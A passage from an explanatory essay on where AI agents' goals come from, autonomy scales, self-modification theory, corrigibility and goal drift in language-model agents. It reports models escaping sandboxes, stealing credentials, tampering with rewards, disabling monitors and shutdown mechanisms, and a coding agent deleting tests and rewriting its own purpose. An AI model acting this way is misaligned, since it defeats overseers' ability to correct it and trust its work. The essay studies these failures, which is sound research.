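In *Representation and Agency*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea explains why consistency might still matter. A person at a buffet may want both to eat and to keep their friends' respect. If they favour food at one moment and respect the next, with no stable way of weighing the two, each action will undo what the last one achieved. Shea argues that agents need mechanisms to keep their goals coherent, and that this need grows as their ways of pursuing goals become more complex. On this view, the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues measured is one part of being an agent. However, a model could also give consistent answers by imitating the opinions of a consistent person, and Zhou and Ackerman's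 result is what one would expect if the model did little more than that.

### A model trained to seek reward

Anthropic took a more direct approach in 2026. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's researchers gave a model from its large Opus class extensive reinforcement learning in many production training environments where cheating could earn reward. They called the result Hacker-Opus and consider it a plausible stand-in for what a normal training run might produce without serious efforts to prevent and detect cheating.

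In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked internal and external systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its reward function. Anthropic had seen reward tampering before, but rarely. In a 2024 experiment, a model trained on a series of easier tasks that could be gamed altered its own reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials.

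Each of these behaviours rules out a simpler description of the model's goal. An answer key helps a system that wants a high score, but not one that wants to solve the problem properly. If tampering with the reward function left the test result unchanged, a system that cared only about passing the test would have no reason to do it, but one that cared about reward itself would. Hacker-Opus is therefore better evidence of a reward-directed goal than case B, where the agent might care about reward, clean reports or getting rid of red error messages.

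The model also gave people advice on building biological weapons when they asked. A goal of earning reward doesn't obviously explain this, unless the model had learned that doing whatever a prompt requests earns reward. The training may have weakened its refusals as well as giving it a new goal, in which case it would be hard to say that the model had simply gained a single goal.

Calling the goal unassigned is also odd, because the researchers meant to produce a misaligned model and chose the environments accordingly. Another company could produce identical weights by accident. A definition based on the trainers' intentions would treat the two models differently, although they would behave the same way and need the same precautions.

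### Systems designed to generate goals

Some engineers want a system to set its own goals. Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno gave an early formal definition of such a system in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995). In their framework, an object has attributes and can perform actions. An agent is an object with at least one goal, and an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation. They define a motivation as a desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate and adopt goals, and that affects how it tries to satisfy them.

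Under this definition, a cup becomes an agent when someone uses it to hold tea, because the user has given it a goal. It would fail the adaptation test. Autonomy is harder to achieve. A robot with a lasting motivation to keep its battery charged can adopt "get to the charging point" as a goal when the charge runs low, and drop it later, without anyone issuing an order.

But someone still had to give the robot that motivation. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes weak from strong autonomy. A system with weak autonomy chooses how to achieve goals that come from outside, while one with strong autonomy sets its own goals and values and can revise them. Yamada thinks strong autonomy requires a "self modification function" that lets the system restructure the part of itself that evaluates actions. A robot that generates errands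 from a fixed desire for electricity sets some of its own goals but can't revise what it values, so it falls between the two.

Curiosity-driven agents, also called autotelic agents (from the Greek words for "self" and "goal"), can choose tasks without anyone assigning them. In *CURIOUS* (2019), Cédric Colas and colleagues built a simulated robot arm that chooses how to divide its practice among several types of task, such as reaching a point, pushing a block and stacking blocks.

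1. From time to time, the agent tests itself on a task, without the random moves it uses for exploration, and records whether it succeeded.
2. For each type of task, it compares its success rate in recent tests with its rate in somewhat older ones. The difference is its learning progress, LP.
3. It chooses a type of task i with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

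where N is the number of types and ε is the share of choices it makes at random.

4. It picks a particular target of that type, such as a place to push the block to, then attempts it and learns from the result.

The table works through the rule with invented results and ε = 0.2.

| Task | Success in ten older tests | Success in ten newer tests | Progress | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
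| Reach a point | 100% | 100% | 0 | 5% |
| Push a block | 30% | 60% | 0.3 | 65% |
| Stack two blocks | 0% | 10% | 0.1 | 25% |
| Move a block that is out of reach | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |

The agent mostly ignores the task it has mastered and the one it can't do. Once it can push blocks reliably, its progress there falls to zero and it switches to stacking. The rule uses the absolute value of progress, so the agent also practices skills that are getting worse. If its success at pushing fell from 100% to 60%, it would return to pushing.

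The designers had listed all the types of task in advance. In a later system, IMAGINE (2020), Colas and colleagues let the agent invent some of its own goals. A simulated companion described in short sentences what the agent had just done, and the agent learned to treat these descriptions as goals. It then made new goals by swapping words that seemed to play the same role. After learning to make animals grow by bringing them food or water, it could set itself the goal of making a plant grow, try both, and find that only water worked. Some of the goals it invented were impossible, such as making furniture grow.

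Whether these agents chose their own goals depends on the definition. The selection rule picks a task such as pushing a block only as a means to learning progress. During an attempt, though, the agent's reward comes from the block's position, not from how much the agent is learning. The tasks therefore act as temporary final goals inside a system whose standing preference for learning progress never changes. This is enough for autonomy under Luck and d'Inverno's definition, but Yamada's strong form would require the agent to be able to replace the preference itself.

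Researchers can also ask a language model to propose tasks. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* describes an agent that generated its own tasks, solved some of them and kept what it learned between runs. It also tended to repeat itself, and small changes to the prompt affected what it did. An agent that is only asked to choose its tasks may lack an explicit rule like the one that directs the curious robot arm away from tasks it has mastered.

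People may also be wrong to expect an AI system's choice of goals to resemble their own. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in an Open-Ended Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained on human choices in psychology experiments. Even Centaur chose substantially different goals from people. Training a model on human choices therefore does not guarantee that it will select goals as people do in a task with a different structure.

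### Purposes of a system's own

The curious agent's preference for progress still came from its designers. In November 2026, Shea argued in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* that the same is true of current AI generally. He holds that AI agents and organisms both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that AI agents' purposes come from outside, while an organism's are its own. He applies this even to systems that pursue goals their makers did not want.

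One way to understand the last claim is that a purpose can be imposed from outside without anyone intending its exact content. Even if Anthropic's customers never asked for a model that steals answer keys, people set up the training, and the reward they chose made the model what it is. When a model overshoots that reward, its purpose is still an imposed one, but distorted. The misalignment is between what the people wanted and what their training selected.

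*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) makes a related distinction between ends that a thing has by nature and ends given to it from outside. An oak grows and reproduces by its nature, whereas a bed serves a function that its maker gave it and its users sustain. The wood in the bed keeps its natural properties, and the silicon in a computer still conducts electricity, but neither fact gives the artefact an end of its own. On this view, maximising reward and completing tasks are external ends for an AI system, like the bed's function.

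The comparison with organisms raises an objection, because evolution gave the hare its fear of foxes just as training gave Hacker-Opus its interest in reward. If a purpose that comes from outside an agent can't be the agent's own, the hare has no purposes of its own either.

A defender can answer that the hare's ancestors survived because fear kept them alive, so the purpose served the creatures that had it. *The Resource Frame* contrasts this with AI development, where engineers select parameters, designs and training methods for how well they perform the tasks people care about and do not optimise for a system's own persistence. A defender can also point to a view of agency described in Quanta Magazine (2026), on which genes may make a hare cautious, but the hare itself decides whether to run left or right by combining what it sees with what it has learned. This second point does little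 to distinguish the hare from language-model agents, which also combine learned dispositions with their current situation.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is stricter, and holds that an AI system lacks values of its own because it doesn't produce its own components, as a living body does. The electricity a data centre consumes keeps the machines running but plays no part in what the model decides. On this account, models have acquired preferences rather than inherent values. Shea is more liberal. He says that a system's own purposes need not have an organic source and that AI systems could move towards having such purposes, and he sees "tiny hints of that already".

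Shea's verdict would therefore change only if a system's purposes arose differently. Finding more misbehaviour would not be enough, and neither would running a model on living tissue. In organisms, he writes, purposes arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", and he finds this synergy missing from current AI. His earlier *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) suggests what that could involve. It ties functions to outcomes that a system produces robustly and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. Learning alone can't be what separates a hare from a language model, since both learn from feedback.

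A goal that nobody assigned might arise in a hypothetical agent that sells programming services, pays for its own servers with the income and copies itself when it can afford to. Versions that earn enough keep running, and the others stop. After many rounds, the surviving agents would pursue income partly because doing so had kept agents like them running, whatever the first programmer had wanted. This history is much closer to the hare's than to Hacker-Opus's. Whether Shea would count this case may depend on how much people still chose which versions survived.

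Biologists also dispute what talk of agency and purpose adds to the study of organisms. Supporters of an "agency perspective" hold that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain organisms' goal-directed activity. *Biological agency* argues that this claim is theoretically unsound and that current biology doesn't support it. Svensson (2026), in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, wants to drop both terms from evolutionary biology. If "purpose" had no place in biology, there would be no biological standard for AI to fall short of. But a purpose of one's own could still be something that natural selection explains. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe a tradition that defines a trait's function by the effects the trait had while selection was acting on it. Such a theory relies on natural selection,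 so the objection to the agency perspective doesn't apply to it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, holds by contrast that AI agents already promote goals of their own. Its evidence includes a version of ChatGPT that flattered users because it had been rewarded for positive responses, and models that attempted blackmail in simulations. Both examples fit Shea's description of misaligned systems with imposed purposes, so the disagreement is mostly about what "own" should mean. For a court deciding who pays for damage, the important fact is that the people in charge couldn't fully control what the agent pursued, and the paper concludes that holding those people accountable won't be enough.

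Shea's question matters more for deciding what to build. He thinks that understanding how a system comes to have its own purposes would let people develop AI as an increasingly powerful tool while living things remain the only source of purpose. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, the engineer Ali Hossaini gives a reason to want this. He considers it a more plausible threat that strong, biological-style agency will emerge in digital systems than that superintelligence will run away, and he thinks such agency could emerge without high intelligence.

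### Ranking autonomy by what happens when nobody asks

Philosophical accounts of this sort are hard to turn into a score. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates systems by their outward behaviour alone. A system at level 0 is inert, at level 1 it responds to explicit triggers, at level 2 it follows preset rules or schedules, and at level 3 it adapts to its context. At level 4 it starts actions from its own internal state, and at level 5 it sets and revises its own goals without outside support. The scale applies these levels to seven dimensions, including goal formation, and scores each dimension once for periods when a user has engaged the system and once for idle periods.

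A system must pass the Idle-Gap Test to reach level 4 for idle periods. An observer removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, then checks whether the system still acts from its internal state. A program that posts a quotation every hour fails, but one that wakes up regularly and acts based on its current state can pass, because the clock only supplies computing time and doesn't determine how the program uses it.

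| System | Goal formation while in use | Goal formation while idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 3 | 0 |
| Hermes Agent | 3 | 2 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 0 |
| Siri | 2 | 0 |

These scores should be treated with a good deal of caution. Presgraves developed Airi, a companion program, and was the only rater. He based Airi's scores on about eleven months of interaction, but he scored the other five systems provisionally, mostly from published material. He raised Airi's idle score for goal formation from 3 to 4 after the program gained new features. That rating depends on his distinction between a clock that merely supplies computing time and one that functions as a rule.

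A more basic problem is that the test detects whether a system needs a trigger, not where its goals came from. The curious robot arm keeps choosing tasks for as long as its program runs, so it would seem to pass, even though its designers wrote the rule it uses to choose them. Hacker-Opus could score zero for idle periods because nobody calls the model between tasks, yet it is clearly the more worrying of the two. An idle score still helps people decide when to monitor a system, since one that starts projects at night needs monitoring then.

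### Who can withdraw the authority

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) classifies agents by whether anyone holds a mandate over them, rather than by where their goals came from. A mandate is an authorisation to act on a person's behalf, which that person can revoke. An agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate over it and autonomous if nobody does, even if all its goals originally came from outside.

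A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous under this definition, and a coding agent that completes a task for a developer is delegated. Holding the mandate is also separate from owning the agent. A vendor might run an agent and be able to shut it down, while a customer holds the mandate and can withdraw the agent's authority. If the customer withdraws that authority and the vendor leaves the agent running, the agent becomes autonomous even though its weights, instructions and goals haven't changed.

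That result sounds strange as a description of the agent, but it sensibly identifies who is responsible for it. If the agent acts under a mandate, the person it acts for is responsible. Otherwise, the owner is. Ferreira's theory also doesn't require tracing a goal back through training data, which may be impossible in practice.

However, having authority over a system does not guarantee control of it. Someone was entitled to change the instructions given to the models that disabled a shutdown mechanism, but in some runs the models carried on anyway. A definition based on mandates would still classify them as delegated. Ferreira partly addresses this problem by requiring every agent, autonomous or delegated, to have an identifiable owner with an effective power to shut it down. Testers would still have to examine behaviour, because whether that power is effective depends on how the agent responds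 when someone uses it.

### The deleted tests and the website

Applied to the developer's night, these definitions give quite different answers.

| Question | Case B: deleted tests | Case E: unrequested website |
|---|---|---|
| Did training supply the goal? | Yes | Possibly |
| Did the agent generate the goal from a motivation? | No sign of it | Only if something like curiosity produced the project |
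| Is it a purpose of the agent's own, in Shea's sense? | No | No |
| Has the agent escaped everyone's mandate? | No | No |

The first row is the most interesting part of case B. During the night, the agent applied an aim it already had to a project where that aim differed from the developer's, rather than generating a new goal. It need not rank above level 3 on Presgraves's scale, since it was adapting to an obstacle in an assigned task. The more damaging of the two events can therefore get the lower score for autonomy.

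Case E looks more like a free choice, and Presgraves's description of level 4 includes a system that starts work on a problem the user hasn't noticed. But the agent might have found an old note in the project folder that read "build a results page" and taken it for an instruction. The developer could test this by deleting the note and repeating the overnight run. If the agent no longer builds the website, the goal came from the context. If it builds a website for every project, whatever the folder contains, the goal more likely came from a habit learned in training.

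A motivated agent would show a different pattern. If it were driven by something like learning progress, it would build a website the first few times, then move on to a database or a game once its skill stopped improving. The developer would need to observe a series of nights, with an agent that could remember the earlier ones, to tell this curiosity from habit, because a single website could come from either.

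The last row of the table gives the developer the quickest remedy. In both cases the agent still acts under delegated authority, although it has gone beyond what the developer authorised. The developer can withdraw the agent's permission to delete files or start new projects before anyone works out where either goal came from.

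## When a rational agent would rewrite its own goals

In case D, the coding agent rewrote the line in its instruction file that stated its purpose. This is self-modification, an action by which a system changes its own later policy, instructions or utility function. According to an old argument in AI safety, a rational agent would almost never change its final goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines an agent that loves books until a random error, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against its original goal. An agent that foresees this while it still loves books has good reason to prevent the change.

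The argument assumes that the agent judges a change of goal by the goal it has now. An agent that compared its possible futures in some other way might well switch goals. Researchers have therefore used mathematics to find out which assumptions the argument requires.

### Hibbard's proof

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) asked whether an agent designed not to deceive itself might rewrite its utility function so that it would deceive itself. In his model, a policy produces an action at each step, along with the policy to use from then on. The agent picks the pair with the highest expected value, discounting later utility.

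Hibbard proves that the best policy will always choose itself as its successor. If another successor were strictly better, it would have to make a better choice than the original policy in at least one later situation. But the original policy, by definition, makes the best available choice in every situation, so no such successor exists.

Hibbard assumes in his proof that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He finds the second assumption reasonable because a change that brings no benefit isn't worth the trouble. But it means he has shown only that an optimal agent can keep its policy. An agent that chose differently between equally good policies might still change.

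### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, removed the need for that tie-breaking rule. In their model, too, one part of each action affects the world and the other selects the agent's next policy or utility function. The agent can make any modification at any step. This exaggerates what real systems can do, but if such an agent leaves its goals alone, an agent with less power to modify itself should as well. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a program that learns from experience still uses one fixed rule to choose its next move based on its whole history.

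Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, which returns a reward between 0 and 1. The interface has a bug: it accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with a constant 1. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, so that each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. A steady utility of r per step is then worth

$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma} = 10r$$

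Suppose that honest play earns 0.6 per step, and that an agent with the constant function plays carelessly and earns 0.1 per step. These payoffs are invented. The table includes payoffs starting from the step after the decision.

| Type of agent | Utility function that scores later steps | Policy expected to choose later moves | Value of playing on | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force by then | Present one | 6 | 10 |
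| Ignorant | Present one | Present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present one | The one in force by then | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that any hedonistic agent, whatever its original goal, always does best by switching to a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same perfect score. A chess-playing agent that made this switch would then value all moves equally. In the worst case, the agent would care only about surviving to keep enjoying its perfect score, and people could find it hard to stop. In milder cases, it wouldn't care whether anyone shut it down.

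The ignorant agent predicts its future actions as if its current policy will choose them, so it sees no difference between modifying itself and not doing so. The theorem for this type states that self-modification leaves the value unchanged and that an optimal agent may do it at any time. The danger is that the agent will modify itself by accident, as when a robot damages its own circuits. Designers who picture an agent as separate from the world it acts on will typically build this type.

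Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted. It foresees that its successor will play badly and judges that play by the utility function it has now. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal by this standard, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. The agent can still rewrite its code to run faster. The result is stronger than Hibbard's because it holds for every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

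The theorem applies to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it. The chess agent's utility function is "reward received", so it could hack the chess program to report victories without changing its goal. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out reward tampering like Hacker-Opus's. Omohundro suggests defining the goal as winning games rather than as a high number in the register that counts wins. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises later work on reward tampering and extends the concern to the people who enforce a goal. If they stand between an agent and that goal, the agent has an incentive to influence them too.

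The theorem also does not imply that the original goal is a good one. If the designers got the utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they intended the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning this.

### A proof before every change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a more cautious design, in which a program can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof-search routine, and axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its utility function and what is known about its environment. The proof-search routine generates candidate rewrites and attempted proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that making the change immediately would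 give higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.

An agent that leaves its code as it is continues to search for rewrites, so the proof also shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for a superior one. The agent doesn't have to calculate either value exactly. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that setting off now is better than staying hungry.

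The machine may replace its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. The chess agent's switch fails this test because the old function assigns it a value of 1 and honest play a value of 6. But the proof requirement protects whatever goal the axioms contain, sensible or not. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one pleasurable action forever earned the most reward, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

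The requirement also makes the machine pass up improvements whose value it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and with limited time and memory the machine will fail to prove many more. Schmidhuber adds that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic version could prove only that a statement is true with some probability.

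### Small errors that grow

Most practical systems settle for decisions that are nearly the best. One might expect a nearly perfect reasoner to protect its goals nearly perfectly, but Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove otherwise. Suppose an agent's initial choice falls short of the best one by at most ε in expected discounted utility. If it can modify itself, the value it loses from step t onwards, measured at step t, can be as large as

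$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

This is because the agent discounts later losses. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so a disaster far in the future can amount to only a small present error. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limits are as follows.

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
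| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 and later | 10 |

This chess agent could accept a successor that plays perfectly for 44 moves and terribly after that, because the later bad play lowers the value it expects today by less than 0.1. An agent that cannot modify itself and stays within ε of the best choice in every situation never loses more than 0.1 at any step.

The loss from mistaken knowledge does not compound in this way. If a perfect optimiser's utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step and its discount factor is 0.9, its loss never exceeds 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9), or 0.2, however long it runs. The optimiser acts consistently on the slightly wrong function and avoids any modification that scores worse under it.

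These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will decay this badly. How much the result matters also depends on why the agent discounts the future. If people really care that little about later steps, the total loss is at most 0.1 by their own standard. If the designers added the discount only to make the calculation manageable, they could eventually lose everything they wanted from the agent.

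### Goals that refer to an outdated picture of the world

An agent should revise its beliefs even if it never revises its goals. Hibbard explains that his proof doesn't prevent this, because an agent can't use its old predictions to recognise a better way of predicting and so has to compare models by how well they fit its past observations. The agent has a problem, however, if its goal is stated in terms of a model that it then replaces. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, after "ontology", the set of things and states that a model of the world contains.

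Suppose engineers who think heat is a fluid build an agent to store as much of that fluid as possible. The agent then discovers that there is no fluid, only moving molecules. It could now aim for a high temperature or a large amount of thermal energy. These goals conflict, since a lake of cool water holds more thermal energy than a cup of boiling water. The old goal doesn't determine which to choose because it assigns no value to arrangements of molecules. De Blanc argues that such an agent needs a well-defined procedure for translating its goal, and that it can't plan towards the goal until it has translated it.

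Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by defining utility over sequences of actions and observations, which the agent can describe in the same terms whatever it comes to believe. But people usually want things that exist outside the agent's observations. Hibbard's example is the goal that John Smith be healthy. He proposes writing such goals as descriptions, which the agent matches to part of whatever model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Bostrom treats the translation as a change in how the agent represents its goal. That seems right when one translation is clearly correct, but choosing between temperature and energy looks more like choosing a new goal.

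### Changing a goal to win trust

An agent may also do better by its present goal if others can see that it has adopted a different one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a game between an AI system and a person called Alice, who can play nice or mean. Suppose the system gains 5 if Alice plays nice and nothing if she plays mean, and loses 2 if it rewards her. The system promises to reward nice play, but once Alice had played nice, it would lose 2 and gain nothing by keeping the promise. Alice foresees this and plays mean, so the system gets nothing.

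If the system visibly changes its utility function to include a heavy penalty for breaking promises, Alice can trust it. She cooperates, the system pays her, and it ends up with a utility of 3 by its original function. Similarly, giving itself a desire for revenge, even when it loses by it, could make the system's threats believable.

Miller and colleagues expect an agent to change its utility function when it expects the change to serve its old utility function better, it cares how others treat it, and those others can at least partly observe its utility function. A system far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to make such a change. They suggest that if systems compete fiercely, the survivors might converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing the others.

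This case falls outside the proofs' assumptions, so it does not refute them. Hibbard assumes that the environment cannot read the agent's program, and Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes does not depend on its self-modifications. Alice reads the program and plays differently because of what she finds. But her trust would be misplaced if the system could change back after she had played. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a reformed AI system searches its own code for a hidden mechanism that would restore its old goal.

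### Goals that allow their own revision

Some goals are about the agent's own goals. Omohundro mentions an agent that wants its stored utility function to read zero for as long as possible. This agent would do best to overwrite the function, though Omohundro doubts that anyone would want to build such a system. Bostrom gives the more familiar example of wanting to become someone who is motivated by compassion. He also notes that an agent might delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth.

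New information can also change what an agent pursues without changing its goal. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false does not need a new utility function when it finds a proof either way.

For safety, the most useful exception would be what researchers call a corrigible goal, one that lets people correct it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a method for turning almost any goal into a corrigible one. In its running example, an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button off to one side disables the requests. Penalising the agent for refusing a request encourages it to press the button first, while rewarding it for accepting one encourages it to trigger requests deliberately.

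Hudson's recipe has three steps.

1. Let the agent refuse an update at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort on blocking requests.
2. Reward each action at once, according to what it would have been worth under the original goal if the agent had refused all updates. Give this same reward whether or not it actually refuses.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting.

With invented values and a bonus of 0.1, the agent's options look like this.

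| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

The agent now does best by going straight to the target and accepting a shutdown if one comes. It receives the reward after selecting an action but before carrying it out, so tampering with its own goal would come too late to increase the reward. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the new goal doesn't reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. One condition is that the original goal must not include its own preservation as an end in itself.

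Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, including Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, using coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson warned the models in the prompt that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they were told to pass the tests and informed that they could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1%. They still cheated about 90% of the time, as expected, because the transformation makes a bad goal correctable without improving it. Since the goal came from a prompt, the result may show only that the models followed a detailed instruction. Hudson suggests applying the transformation in training, which would be a better test.

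### Systems with no written utility function

None of today's language-model agents contains code that specifies what it is maximising. Omohundro expected that a system that examined itself would remove inconsistencies in its preferences, because acting on them wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. He also expected the system to write down its goals as a utility function, so that later versions could not misinterpret them.

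*AI prediction case study 5* identifies a key assumption of Omohundro's, that an agent would rebuild itself so that its choices fit a utility function, and objects that the theorem behind this assumption does not directly support it. The theorem shows that others can exploit an agent whose choices fit no utility function. Whether the agent would rebuild itself to prevent this depends on the resources that would take and on how likely exploitation is. Bostrom makes a similar point about inconsistent beliefs, which do little harm to an agent that never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

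The theorem about realistic agents applies to any system whose policy is optimal for some utility function when the effects of self-modification are taken into account, even if that function isn't written down. But any behaviour fits some utility function. An observer who chose the function afterwards could fit one to an agent that played chess on Monday and draughts on Tuesday, and the theorem would then rule out nothing. It makes a prediction only if there is independent evidence of what the system is pursuing and how it evaluates changes to itself.

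That evidence is limited for language models. The aversion to value change that Mazeika and colleagues found in more capable models fits the goal-preservation argument. But given the results of Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions, we can't assume that a model will act to keep its values just because it says it would rather keep them.

A system could also become hard to correct without protecting any goal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) considers agents that can rewrite how they learn. Such an agent might learn both from success at its task and from human corrections. If it repeatedly adjusts itself to do better at the task, it may give corrections less and less weight until they have almost no effect. It would still look competent and might pass every test of its current behaviour. The paper supports this with only a small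 artificial experiment, but ordinary neural networks are known to lose some of their ability to learn during long training. A theory that covers only whether an agent keeps its utility function would not account for this failure.

The three types of agent at least suggest a way to investigate case D. A developer could give the agent the chance to write an easier purpose into its instruction file, telling it on some runs that later sessions will read the file and on others that they won't. An agent that makes the edit equally often in both cases is ignoring the effect on its later behaviour. If it makes the edit more often when told that later sessions will read the file, it may be judging the future by the easier purpose, as the hedonistic agent does. If it refuses mainly when told that they will read it, it is protecting its present purpose.

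## Goal changes observed in language-model agents

The theorems about goal preservation concern agents that compare a goal change with the alternatives before making it. Real agents can also undergo goal drift, in which they gradually depart from an assigned goal during a task without deciding to change it. In goal revision, an agent deliberately replaces one goal with another. Experimenters usually study drift by giving an agent a long task with distractions, and revision by letting an agent edit its own instructions.

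### Drift in a simulated investment fund

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured drift by having language models manage a fictional fund's portfolio. The system prompt assigned a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the fund's companies. At each step, representing a quarter of a year, the model received a budget and a list of stocks. Some stocks suited the assigned goal and others a competing goal, profit, so every purchase showed which goal the model was pursuing.

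Each model first did baseline runs, with only the system prompt in its context, no stocks in its portfolio and nobody arguing for another goal. The baseline matters because a model may choose badly even when nothing distracts it, and that isn't drift. Let $\phi_b$ be the share of the budget that went into suitable stocks in the baseline run and $\phi_e$ the share in the test run. The drift score is

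$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

A model that invests 80% of its budget suitably during the baseline and 60% during the test scores 0.2. The researchers ran each condition with 20 random seeds and averaged the scores.

The model encountered the competing goal in two ways. In the first, it faced pressure over 30 steps. News articles reported rival funds' success, stakeholders complained by email about the fund's direction, and once the model had bought unsuitable stocks, further articles praised its strategy. None of these messages told the model outright to change its goal. In the second, the system prompt told the model to pursue profit as a temporary means until the fund managed $5 billion, then to go back to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The model had to notice for itself when the fund had reached that size.

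All four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted under pressure when the prompt simply stated the goal. Models told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. The more capable models did not drift less in the profit version, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had the highest scores. Adding to the prompt that this was the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

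Even with that stronger prompt, most models had trouble returning to their original goal after pursuing a temporary one, especially when they had spent longer on the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens. Its purchases never scored above zero for drift in 240 runs, although it left a few unsuitable stocks unsold in the hardest conditions. The other models were also worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

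Arike and colleagues conclude that drift comes mainly from pattern-matching, in which a model continues the behaviour it finds in its context. To test whether a model loses track of an instruction 100,000 tokens back, they replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. With one exception, drift was much lower than before, so distance alone explains little. They then kept the messages the model had received but replaced its own replies with meaningless strings. Drift rose with the number of such replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected.

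They call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test is also flawed, because a model that copied the meaningless strings couldn't use its tools, and this counted as complete drift even though the model had hardly taken up a new goal. Still, pattern-matching would explain why a firm prompt helped more against pressure than after a temporary goal. A model that starts on the right goal can withstand pressure by repeating what it did before, but after a temporary goal, the same repetition keeps it on the wrong one.

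Longer runs also suggest that memory is only part of the problem. A run of *Vending-Bench*, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, can take more than 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered, and these breakdowns had no clear link to how full its context was. But the survey also lists condensing old context as a separate cause of drift.

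### Drift inherited from another model

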